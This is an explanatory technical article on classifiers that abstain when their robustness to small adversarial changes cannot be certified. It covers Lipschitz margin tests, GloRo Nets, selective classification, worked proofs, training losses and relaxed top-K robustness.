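# Classifiers that abstain when their robustness cannot be certified

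## What a certified prediction is and what rejecting an input means

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers return a label for every input, even when the label is doubtful. A certified classifier with a reject option returns a label only when a calculation proves that no small change to the input would change the label. Otherwise it returns ⊥, which means "no answer". Rejecting an input and abstaining on it both mean returning ⊥. Researchers have mostly studied image classifiers and changes whose size they fix in advance, so the proofs do not extend to, say, a photograph of the same object from another angle.

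Classifiers that abstain when their robustness cannot be certified combine two lines of research. The first dates from the 1950s and concerns when a classifier should decline to answer because it would probably be wrong. The second grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network give a different answer.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

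In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered inputs adversarial examples. They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to look for the smallest change that would make the network return a chosen wrong class. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, an image network of the time, the average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Random changes do far less harm. On one small network for handwritten digits, optimised changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made every answer wrong, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. So a classifier can do well in tests on noisy images and still misclassify images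 that are almost identical to ones it gets right.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that networks return these wrong answers with high confidence. They blamed the networks' nearly linear behaviour. An image has thousands of pixels, and tiny changes to them that all push a score the same way add up to a large change in the score. Untrained networks can have this weakness too. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights, a single step of gradient descent very probably finds an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input as a vector and d is the number of values in it. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388,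 so the change is roughly a 388th of the image's length, times a constant that depends on the network's design. The theorem assumes a fixed depth and a smooth activation function.

Early defences were heuristic. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) recall in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that new attacks repeatedly broke them, and that many of the defences in papers at one 2018 conference proved inadequate soon after the papers were accepted. These failures are the main argument for asking for proofs of robustness.

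A proof needs an exact meaning for "small change", and a norm supplies it. The ℓ2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes; the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. All inputs within distance ε of x, in the chosen norm, make up the ε-ball around x, and ε is the perturbation radius. On the 28-by-28-pixel digits of the MNIST dataset, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. A change of that size can turn two pixels from black to white, or shift all 784 of them by about 0.056. A model F is locally robust at x if it returns the same class everywhere in the ball:

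‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

If an input has only two values, it can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. A classifier with two classes colours the sheet red where it returns one class and blue where it returns the other, with a boundary between them. The inputs within distance ε of a point form a disc around it (or a square, under the ℓ∞ norm). The model is locally robust at that point if the whole disc is one colour. If the boundary crosses the disc, some change of at most ε to the input changes the predicted class.

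No classifier that uses both colours can be locally robust at every point. Suppose a red point and a blue point are 8 units apart. Whatever the colour of the midpoint between them, one half of the line still has a red end and a blue end. The same is true each time that half is divided again, and after n steps the two ends are 8/2ⁿ apart. With ε = 0.5, four steps are enough to find a red point and a blue point within ε of each other, and the classifier is locally robust at neither. This holds however the classifier was trained, so better training can move the boundary away from the images that matter but cannot remove it.

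The model can reject every point within ε of the decision boundary by returning ⊥ instead of a class. At every other point, the original classifier is locally robust. Leino and colleagues build this rule into the network as an extra output, in a design they call the GloRo Net, and aim for the rejected region to fall where few real images lie.

### Certificates

Identifying exactly which inputs lie too close to the decision boundary would require each input's distance to the boundary, which is very hard to compute for a neural network. A certificate is a partial substitute. It is a proof, computed for one input, that the model is locally robust there. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees of this kind. Each guarantee is a lower bound, specific to the input,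 on the size of the change needed to alter the decision.

The margin is the predicted class's score minus the highest other score. If its minimum over the ball is positive, the predicted class wins everywhere in the ball. A complete verifier finds this minimum exactly. An incomplete verifier, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, finds a lower bound on the minimum, which is faster to compute. A positive bound certifies the input, but a negative one is inconclusive because the minimum may still be positive.

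A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in the ball around it. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, in which case it fails only by answering "unknown". A complete verifier never fails to certify a robust input, a mistake that *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as a false alarm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a complete verifier as one that produces a counterexample whenever the model is not locally robust.

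Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, common units that keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Known methods can therefore take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The survey *SoK* (2020) found that complete methods, and the tightest incomplete ones, could handle only networks of the size people use for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

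A classifier that must decide immediately whether to answer relies on an incomplete test, so it will reject some inputs at which it is robust. Such a rejection means only that the test failed to prove robustness, and an attack would not necessarily succeed. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that the certified share of a test set is therefore only a lower bound on the robust share.

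### The Lipschitz margin test

The cheapest certificate rests on a limit to how fast the margin can fall. A function has Lipschitz constant L if a change of size δ in its input never changes its output by more than Lδ. Write f_i(x) for the score of class i, let j be the predicted class at x, and for each rival class i take the difference m_i(x) = f_j(x) − f_i(x). Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant for all these differences. Then for any x′ in the ε-ball around x,

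m_i(x′) ≥ m_i(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ m_i(x) − Lε.

The margin at x is the smallest of the m_i(x). If it exceeds Lε, the right-hand side is positive for every rival, so class j keeps the highest score at x′ and the model is locally robust at x. Dividing the margin by L gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change. For example, with a margin of 3 and L = 2, no change to the input smaller than 1.5 can alter the predicted class.

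The constant depends on which rate of change one bounds. Leino and colleagues bound the rate of change of each score i separately by K_i. They require the predicted class j to lead each other class i by more than (K_i + K_j)ε, since one score may fall while the other rises. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the rate of change of the whole score vector in the ℓ2 norm by L_F and require a margin of √2·L_F·ε, because the difference between two entries can change by at most √2 times the change in the vector.

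The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid Lipschitz bound for the whole network. Software can compute this product once, after training, and certifying a prediction then takes no more computation than an ordinary run of the network.

The method's bound is loose. Each layer's slope is steepest in a particular direction, and these directions rarely line up across successive layers, so the product of the layers' steepest slopes is too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the looseness on a network trained in the ordinary way. Their computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere, which was in turn 1.13 times the steepest slope near the input. The radius calculated from that local slope was still smaller than the smallest successful attack by a factor of 1.82. Together, these factors made the certified radius roughly eighty times smaller than the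 smallest successful attack. With bounds that loose, a classifier would reject nearly everything, so certified classifiers of this type need training that keeps L small.

Two other kinds of certificate recur in the literature. Bound propagation, which *TorchLean* (2026) formalises in the proof language Lean, works through the network layer by layer to compute lower and upper bounds on every class's score that hold for all inputs in the ball. It certifies the input if the predicted class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound. Randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and its certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

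### The reject option

The idea of declining to answer is much older than certification. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should reject whenever 1 − p exceeds c. At c = 0.2 it should answer only when p is above 0.8, and the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes. The rule carries over to other losses, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it as rejecting when the expected loss is at least c. Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error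 and reject tradeoff* (1970), related the error rate of the optimal rule to its rejection rate.

Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, and in practice they are not. El-Yaniv and Wiener, who adopted the name "selective classification", wanted results that hold for an unknown distribution of inputs. They describe a selective classifier by a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it rejects. Its coverage is the average of g, that is, the share of inputs it answers. Its selective risk is the average loss on those inputs:

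coverage = E[g(x)], selective risk = E[loss · g(x)] / coverage.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the selective risk is the selective error, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. A stricter g usually lowers both coverage and selective risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, which reaches the classifier's ordinary error rate at full coverage. A user can fix a tolerable error and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise error; *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as separate optimisation problems.

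Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the method to deep networks. As a measure of confidence they took the largest output of the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into positive numbers summing to 1. They sorted about 5,000 labelled images by confidence and ran a binary search for a threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the selective error met a chosen target, allowing a 0.1% chance that the bound would fail. Then they measured coverage and error on another 5,000 or so. On CIFAR-10, where their network had an error of about 6.5% when it answered everything, the results were these:

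| Target error | Coverage | Selective error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |

Rejecting about a fifth of the images removed most of the error. On ImageNet, a far harder set of photographs, the network could classify almost 60% of the images with a guarantee that the right class was among its top five guesses 98% of the time.

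How good such a curve can be depends on the order in which the classifier rejects inputs. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, compares real curves with the ideal one, on which a model rejects all its mistakes before anything else. Rescaling the confidence values without changing their order does not close the part of the gap between real and ideal curves that comes from bad ordering.

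### Low confidence and a missing certificate

Rejecting for low confidence and rejecting for lack of a certificate work in similar ways. With two classes, the softmax confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so a threshold on confidence is a threshold on the margin. The Lipschitz test with a single L for the whole network also applies a threshold to the margin, Lε. The two methods set their thresholds differently. Geifman and El-Yaniv use labelled examples to set a threshold that controls the error rate on further inputs from the same source, but the guarantee no longer holds once an adversary picks the inputs. The Lipschitz threshold is calculated from the steepness of the network, without labels, and its guarantee holds for every point of the ball, including any that an adversary picks. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises confidence sharply but leaves the certified radius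 unchanged, because L also grows tenfold.

Brau and colleagues give a case where a confidence threshold and a certificate requirement disagree. At one CIFAR-10 image, a standard network (a ResNet-56) has a margin of 10.2, but the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which by their formula means a margin of about 0.34. After a plain softmax, the ResNet's confidence is above 99.9%, while the other network's cannot exceed 59%. A confidence threshold of 90% would therefore accept the ResNet's answer and reject the other network's, whereas requiring a certificate at ε = 0.2 would reject the ResNet's answer and accept the other network's.

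Rejections for lack of a certificate also don't fit neatly into the usual types. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data, and lists adversarial examples among the novelties. An input without a certificate may fit neither type, since it can be a typical image with one plausible label that is rejected only because the bound on L is loose.

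Rejecting an input for lack of a proof has a precedent in El-Yaniv and Wiener's work. They assume that the true labelling rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules, and their classifier answers only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree. The assumption is strong, but under it the classifier never errs. For a finite set of candidates they could also guarantee good coverage, but for linear classifiers they constructed a distribution of inputs on which any learner with zero error has to reject everything. A robustness certificate doesn't need their assumption, but it proves only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

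### One hundred test inputs

Suppose a certified classifier meets 100 unperturbed test inputs, with the following result (the numbers are invented):

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified (answered) | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Not certified (rejected) | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Clean accuracy counts every correct prediction, certified or not, so it is 60% + 28% = 88%. Verified-robust accuracy (VRA), which Brau and colleagues call certified robust accuracy, counts only predictions that are both correct and certified, so it is 60%. Coverage, the share of inputs with certified predictions, is 64%. Selective error, the share of those certified predictions that are wrong, is 4 out of 64, or 6.25%, about half the 12% error the classifier would have if it never abstained.

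The four certified wrong answers are not certifier errors. If the classifier mistakes a handwritten 4 for a 9 and certifies the result, it also classifies every image in the ball around that 4 as a 9, so the certificate is true. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of prediction.

An attacker who changes one of the 60 inputs counted in the VRA by at most ε cannot make the classifier return a wrong class, though the altered input may lose its certificate, in which case the classifier returns ⊥. The 36 rejected inputs do not have this protection, because a small change to one of them may produce an input that the classifier certifies with the wrong label. Coverage and selective error on clean inputs therefore do not guarantee how the classifier behaves under attack.

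VRA equals coverage times one minus the selective error (0.64 × 0.9375 = 0.60), so VRA alone does not determine the selective error. A classifier with 60 certified right answers and no certified wrong ones has the same VRA and a selective error of zero. With ten certified wrong answers, VRA is still 60%, but coverage rises to 70% and one answer in seven is wrong. The certificate is also not the best filter if mistakes are the only concern. With an ideal ordering of the inputs, the original classifier could answer all 88 that it gets right and reject the 12 that it gets wrong. The certified version answers 24 fewer and still makes four mistakes, but its answers are stable within ε.

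## Proofs: a classifier that rejects inputs near its decision boundary

Local robustness applies to a single input, and no classifier that predicts two or more classes can be locally robust at every input. A classifier that can abstain by returning ⊥ can satisfy what Leino and colleagues call global robustness, a condition on every pair of inputs. They also showed how to build networks that satisfy it, and their proofs are short.

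### Global robustness

To compare two outputs when either may be ⊥, Leino and colleagues define a relation that treats ⊥ as agreeing with everything. Write c₁ ~ c₂ if c₁ = ⊥, or c₂ = ⊥, or c₁ = c₂. A model F is globally robust at radius ε if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε implies F(x₁) ~ F(x₂).

For any two inputs within ε of each other, the classifier either assigns both the same class or returns ⊥ for at least one. On the coloured sheet of paper, a blank strip more than ε wide must therefore separate red from blue.

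⊥ agrees with both red and blue, but red does not agree with blue, so a model can meet the condition and still use both colours. In such a model, any path from a red point to a blue point in steps of at most ε must pass through at least one rejected point.

A model that rejects every input is globally robust at every radius but has a VRA of zero. A model that gives every input the same class is also globally robust at every radius. Global robustness is therefore useful only together with a high VRA.

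### The ⊥ score

A GloRo Net starts from an ordinary network f, which gives an input x a list of scores y = f(x). Let j be the class with the highest score, and let K_i be a Lipschitz constant for the score of class i. Within distance ε of x, the score of class j can fall by at most K_jε, and the score of a rival i can rise by at most K_iε. The GloRo Net adds both amounts to the rival's score and takes the largest result over all rivals as the score of ⊥:

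y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε].

It then returns the output with the highest score, counting ⊥ as one more class.

Suppose three classes have scores 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and every K_i is 1. At ε = 0.5, the other two classes give 2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5 and 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, so the ⊥ score is 3.5. Class 1 has a higher score, 4.0, so the network predicts class 1. At ε = 0.8, the ⊥ score is 2.5 + 1.6 = 4.1, so the network rejects the input. The limit is ε = 0.75, where 2.5 + 2ε = 4.0 and the two scores tie. The network has to reject the input in a tie, because classes 1 and 2 could both score 3.25 at a distance of exactly 0.75. Programmers can easily get ties wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that the original GloRo code certified any input whose scores were all equal.

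A class other than the runner-up can set the limit. If K₃ is 4 and the other two constants stay at 1, class 3 catches up with class 1 when 1.0 + 5ε = 4.0, which gives ε = 0.6. Class 2 doesn't catch up until ε = 0.75.

Adding K_i and K_j assumes that a single change to the input can make one score fall as fast as possible and the other rise as fast as possible. Many changes move both scores the same way. Leino and colleagues therefore give a tighter version, which replaces K_i + K_j with K*_ij, a Lipschitz constant for the difference f_j − f_i. Tobler and colleagues show how to compute it for a network of matrix layers and ReLUs. The last layer multiplies the previous layer's output by one row of weights, w_i, to get the score of class i. The difference between two scores therefore depends only on the difference between two rows, and

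K*_ij = P · ‖w_j − w_i‖,

where P is a Lipschitz constant for all the layers before the last. Suppose P = 1, w_j = (4, 3) and w_i = (3, 4). Each row has length 5, so K_i + K_j = 10, but the difference (1, −1) has length 1.41. A lead of 1.5 then certifies a radius of 1.06 instead of 0.15. The gain is large when two rows point in nearly the same direction and disappears when they point in opposite directions.

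### Why every answer is locally robust

Suppose the GloRo Net answers with class j at x, which means that f_j(x) > y_⊥. Take any x′ within ε of x and any rival class i. Then

f_i(x′) ≤ f_i(x) + K_iε ≤ y_⊥ − K_jε < f_j(x) − K_jε ≤ f_j(x′).

The Lipschitz constants limit how far each score can move between x and x′, so f_i(x′) ≤ f_i(x) + K_iε and f_j(x) − K_jε ≤ f_j(x′). The definition of y_⊥ gives f_i(x) + K_iε ≤ y_⊥ − K_jε, and y_⊥ < f_j(x) because the network did not return ⊥ at x. Together, these inequalities give f_i(x′) < f_j(x′) for every class i ≠ j. Class j therefore still has the highest score at x′, and the GloRo Net must return either j or ⊥ there.

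In the example where every K_i is 1, class 1 scores at least 3.5 and class 2 at most 3.0 throughout the ball of radius 0.5. For radius 0.8 the limits are 3.2 and 3.3, so the calculation cannot rule out a change of class. The proof for the tighter version has the same form, with K*_ijε as the limit on how much j's lead over i can shrink.

### Certifying at half the radius

A GloRo Net that tests for local robustness at ε/2 is globally robust at ε. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart, and that the network outputs class c₁ at x₁ and c₂ at x₂. Their midpoint is at most ε/2 from each. Since the underlying classifier is locally robust at both points, its class at the midpoint must equal both c₁ and c₂, so c₁ = c₂. If the network rejects x₁ or x₂, the definition of global robustness holds anyway.

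This argument does not depend on Lipschitz constants. Any classifier becomes globally robust at ε if it answers only when some sound method certifies it at ε/2. By the same reasoning, if it answers only when certified at the full radius ε, inputs that get different answers are more than 2ε apart. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a theorem that also involves a factor of two. Given a detector that withstands attacks at distance ε, one can build a classifier that withstands attacks at ε/2, though the classifier is impractically slow.

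### What each radius guarantees in use

Someone who runs a classifier usually sees only the input that arrives, z, and not the original, x, which an attacker may have altered. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most ε, so that x lies within ε of z. If the model certifies z at radius ε, the underlying classifier gives x and z the same class, so the attack has not changed the class. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used this argument to detect attacks. Their test catches every input whose class an attacker has changed within the allowed distance. It also flags some harmless inputs, and an input that passes may still be misclassified, because the classifier may have been wrong about x.

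Certifying z at ε/2 gives a weaker guarantee. If the model would also have answered at x, global robustness ensures that the two answers are the same. But if it would have rejected x, its answer at z may differ from the underlying classifier's prediction at x.

An example on the number line shows the difference. Suppose the underlying classifier labels negative numbers red and positive numbers blue, and the score difference is the number itself, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Let ε = 1.

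| Test radius | Inputs the model rejects | Attacker moves −0.6 to 0.4 | Attacker moves −0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Rejects | Answers "blue" |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | Rejects | Rejects |

With a test radius of 0.5, the attacker gets a "blue" label for an original on the red side. Global robustness still holds because the model would have rejected the original, −0.3, rather than labeling it red. A test radius of 1 prevents this attack but doubles the width of the rejected band.

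Neither radius ensures that the model still answers after an attack. That requires the top class to have a larger lead on the original input. An attack of size ε reduces the lead of class j over class i by at most (K_i + K_j)ε, so an input that passes the test at 2ε still passes it at ε after the attack.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that a certificate does not show whether an attack has occurred, because an adversarial example can also be certified. On the line, an attacker who moves an input from −0.6 to 1.1 gets a certified "blue" even at test radius 1. This does not contradict Wong and Kolter's argument, which assumes that no attack moves an input by more than ε, because this attack moves it by 1.7. But the certificate gives the deployer no evidence that the assumption holds. Cullen and colleagues also recommend showing certificates only to people with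 trusted access to the model, since an attacker can use a certificate to rule out places to look for adversarial examples.

### Why one bound for the whole input space can be enough

The constant K_i limits the slope of a score everywhere, including regions that contain no real images. Certifying one input only requires the steepest slope inside its ε-ball, which is the local Lipschitz constant. The local constant is never larger than the global one and is often much smaller, so using it may certify more inputs. However, it takes more computation because a program has to compute the local constant afresh for every input.

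Suppose f equals −1 up to x = 1.4, rises linearly to +1 at x = 1.6, and stays there, where negative values mean red and positive values mean blue. With ε = 1, f is flat throughout the balls around x = 0 and x = 3, so the local constant is 0 at both points and certifies both. The global constant is 10, so the global test certifies neither point, because it requires |f| > 10 and |f| is only 1 at each. If we replace f with g(x) = x − 1.5, the boundary stays at 1.5 and both points keep their colours. But g has slope 1 everywhere and |g| = 1.5 at both points, so the global test certifies both.

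Let S be any finite set of points, and suppose a classifier can be certified at every point of S using local constants. Leino and colleagues proved that there is then another classifier that gives the same answers on S and can be certified at every point of S, at the same radius, using its global constant.

By the midpoint argument, points of S with different classes are more than 2ε apart. To construct the replacement, divide the input space into Voronoi cells, so that each location belongs to the cell of the nearest point of S. Let B be the union of the walls between cells whose points have different classes, and let d(x) be the distance from x to B. With two classes, define g(x) as d(x)/ε on one side of B and −d(x)/ε on the other.

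The slope of g never exceeds 1/ε. If two inputs lie on the same side of B, their distances to B differ by at most the distance between them. If they lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses B, so their distances to B add up to at most the length of that line.

We still have to check that g is large enough on S. Any location on a wall is equally far from the two points of S whose cells the wall separates, and no other point of S is closer. Those two points are more than 2ε apart, so the location is more than ε from every point of S. Hence |g| is greater than 1 on all of S, and these points pass the global test, which requires more than ε · (1/ε) = 1. (The published proof has ε instead of 2ε at this step, but the theorem still holds.) For more than two classes, g assigns the score d(x)/ε to the class of the nearest point in S and 0 to every other class, and the tighter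 test with K*_ij certifies the points.

In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) extended the result from a finite set to every robust input. He set the predicted class's score to the input's distance from the classifier's own boundary, and every other score to 0. The difference between any two scores then has Lipschitz constant 1, and the test accepts exactly the inputs that are at least ε from the boundary. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded that a Lipschitz limit restricts the slope of the scores but not the shape of the boundary. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions. To show how flexible such networks are, they trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in a hundred classes, after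 replacing the labels with random ones.

These theorems all prove that a suitable function exists, but Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find it. Their theorem covers only the points in S, so it guarantees nothing about new images. Ordinary networks also can't match Leino's ideal score exactly. Networks built from ReLUs or from MinMax units, which sort values in pairs, are piecewise linear, meaning that their graphs are made of flat pieces. Where the decision boundary has a corner, the points at distance ε from the corner form an arc, which flat pieces can only approximate.

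Leino's example is the function max(x₁, x₂), whose boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. At the point (0.9ε, 0.9ε) the function equals 0.9ε, so the test rejects the point, although it is about 1.27ε from the boundary. Two hidden units are enough to represent this boundary, but when Leino trained networks on data that curved closely around the corner, he needed 200 to certify nearly all of it. The share of rejected points that are robust grows with dimension. It is about 21% in the square of side ε just beyond a two-dimensional corner and, by Leino's formula, 99.8% in the corresponding ten-dimensional cube. Nothing in training pushes the network to round off a corner unless a training image lies near it, so a new image near another corner may be robust and still fail the test.

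*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) proves that ReLU networks in which no layer can stretch a vector can still approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Programs usually compute a network's Lipschitz bound layer by layer, and researchers had suspected that ReLU networks with a limit on every layer could not represent all the functions they might need. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. The construction moves the data from input to output in J small steps, which together multiply the result by cos(π/(2J))^J. With 100 steps the loss is about 1.2%, and it tends to zero as J grows. For two classes, the theorem applies to Leino's ideal score, so some ReLU network with a layer-by-layer bound of 1 certifies all the robust inputs in the set except those only just beyond ε from the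 boundary. That network may need enormous width and depth, and the theorem does not show how to train it.

### Training

Since ⊥ is one more output, the usual training procedure applies. A label is normally a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Leino and colleagues append a 0 for ⊥, so it is never the correct label. They minimise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

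Suppose class 1 is correct in the example with scores 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Without ⊥, the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. At ε = 0.5, the ⊥ score of 3.5 lowers the probability to 0.53 and raises the loss to 0.63. At ε = 0.8, the loss is 0.87. Training can reduce the loss by widening the lead of class 1 or by reducing the constants K_i, which depend on the network's weights. So the loss penalises a steep slope anywhere in the network, even if the slope near the training images is gentle.

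The extra loss has a simple form. If p is the probability of the correct class without ⊥, and q is the probability that ⊥ takes once it is present, the correct class is left with p(1 − q). The loss is therefore −ln p − ln(1 − q), where the first term rewards a correct prediction and the second rewards a certifiable one. Leino and colleagues obtained a higher VRA by weighting the two aims separately, with a loss modelled on an earlier method called TRADES:

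loss = cross-entropy of f + λ · D_KL(f̄ ‖ f).

f̄ is the network with ⊥, and f is the network without it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ is its weight. In the opposite order, from f to f̄, the divergence equals −ln(1 − q), so λ = 1 would give back the plain cross-entropy. The printed order needs a convention for the ⊥ entry that f lacks. TRADES measures robustness by running attacks, which can miss the worst change within the ball, whereas the ⊥ score can only overstate the effect of that change, provided that the K_i are true upper bounds. Leino and colleagues often raised λ gradually during training, and they trained at a slightly larger radius than they wanted to certify, for example 1.74 for a target of 1.58. With this training they certified more test images than earlier methods with deterministic guarantees.

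In Lipschitz-Margin Training, Tsuzuku and colleagues had used a similar idea, but they added the same allowance, √2·ε times the Lipschitz constant, to the score of every class except the correct one. This penalises even classes whose boundaries are far from the image. A GloRo Net keeps the original scores unchanged and adds one new score, determined by the closest competing class. Brau and colleagues describe two later refinements. EMMA makes the allowance depend on each image's runner-up class, and the loss of a network called BRONet puts less weight on images that already comfortably exceed the target margin.

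All these losses need a Lipschitz constant at every training step. Leino and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a convolution has one too, since it is a linear map. A ReLU layer counts as 1, because replacing negative values with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The product may be larger than the true constant, and *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) points out that the network then rejects more inputs than necessary.

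The power method estimates the spectral norm of a matrix W. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches the norm. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, starting from the diagonal direction, successive estimates are about 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. The weights change little from one training step to the next, so Leino and colleagues keep the vector from the previous step and usually run only a few repetitions, often five. After training, they run the method until it converges. The estimates approach the norm from below, so stopping too early underestimates it. This does little harm during training, but a final certificate needs a true upper bound.

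Many newer designs fix the Lipschitz constant in advance. Composing layers that each have constant 1 gives a network with constant at most 1, and Brau and colleagues call this by far the most common choice in the literature. A layer can be given constant 1 by dividing its weight matrix by the matrix's spectral norm. Another method computes the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ freely.

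A network with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot make its scores arbitrarily large on a bounded set of images, so the cross-entropy never reaches zero, and the loss keeps rewarding wider margins even on images the network already classifies correctly. Béthune and colleagues found that multiplying the scores by a fixed factor inside the loss controls this effect. A large factor favours accuracy and a small one favours wide margins, and they attribute part of these networks' reputation for poor accuracy to researchers leaving the factor at its default of 1.

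## Proofs: relaxed guarantees that need no gap between similar classes

A globally robust classifier must reject a strip of inputs between any two classes, however similar they are. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) argued that this needlessly reduces coverage where classes overlap. One of their examples is EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images in ten classes such as "highway", "river" and "pasture". Each 64-by-64-pixel image has exactly one label but can show a highway crossing a river. Either label would then be reasonable, and a good classifier may well give both a high score. The standard test rejects such an image because a small change to it could swap the order of the two scores.

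Leino and Fredrikson therefore let the classifier return a small set of labels and require only that the set stay the same when the input changes slightly. If the set is {highway, river}, it doesn't matter which of the two scores is higher, so the classifier needs no gap between those classes.

### Why top-k robustness is not a relaxation

Fᵏ(x) denotes the set of the k highest-scoring classes at x. Image benchmarks often report top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is in this set. Its counterpart, top-k robustness, holds at x if Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x) for every x′ within ε of x. For k = 1, this is ordinary local robustness.

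Raising k can only increase accuracy, since a class in the top one is also in the top two, but it can lose robustness. Suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 score 4.0, 2.5 and 2.2, and a change of size ε can shrink the lead of any class over any other by up to 1. Class 1 leads by 1.5, so it stays first and the model is top-1 robust. But class 2 leads class 3 by only 0.3, so some change puts class 3 second and turns the top-2 set from {1, 2} into {1, 3}. A classifier that required top-2 robustness would therefore reject an input that the standard test accepts.

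Relaxed top-K (RTK) robustness avoids this by requiring top-k robustness for at least one k from 1 to K. Any input that passes the standard test still passes, with k = 1. If the scores are 4.0, 3.6 and 1.0, with the same slack of 1, the standard test rejects the input because class 1 leads by only 0.4. But classes 1 and 2 both lead class 3 by at least 2.6, so the set {1, 2} cannot change, and the RT2 test (K = 2) certifies the input. K has to be smaller than the number of classes because the set of all classes never changes, so the test would accept every input.

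### The margins and the ⊥ score

Leino and Fredrikson build the test into a GloRo Net by changing its ⊥ score. As before, K*_ij is a Lipschitz constant for the difference f_j − f_i. They compute three margins:

mᵏ_j(x) = f_j(x) − max over i ∉ Fᵏ(x) of [f_i(x) + εK*_ij]

mᵏ(x) = min over j ∈ Fᵏ(x) of mᵏ_j(x)

m(x) = max over k ≤ K of mᵏ(x)

The margin mᵏ_j is the lead of class j over the classes outside the set after the worst possible change. The margin mᵏ is the smallest mᵏ_j among the classes in the set, and m is the largest mᵏ across set sizes. The ⊥ score is the highest class score minus m(x), so the network answers exactly when m(x) is positive. For K = 1, this reduces to the tighter GloRo rule.

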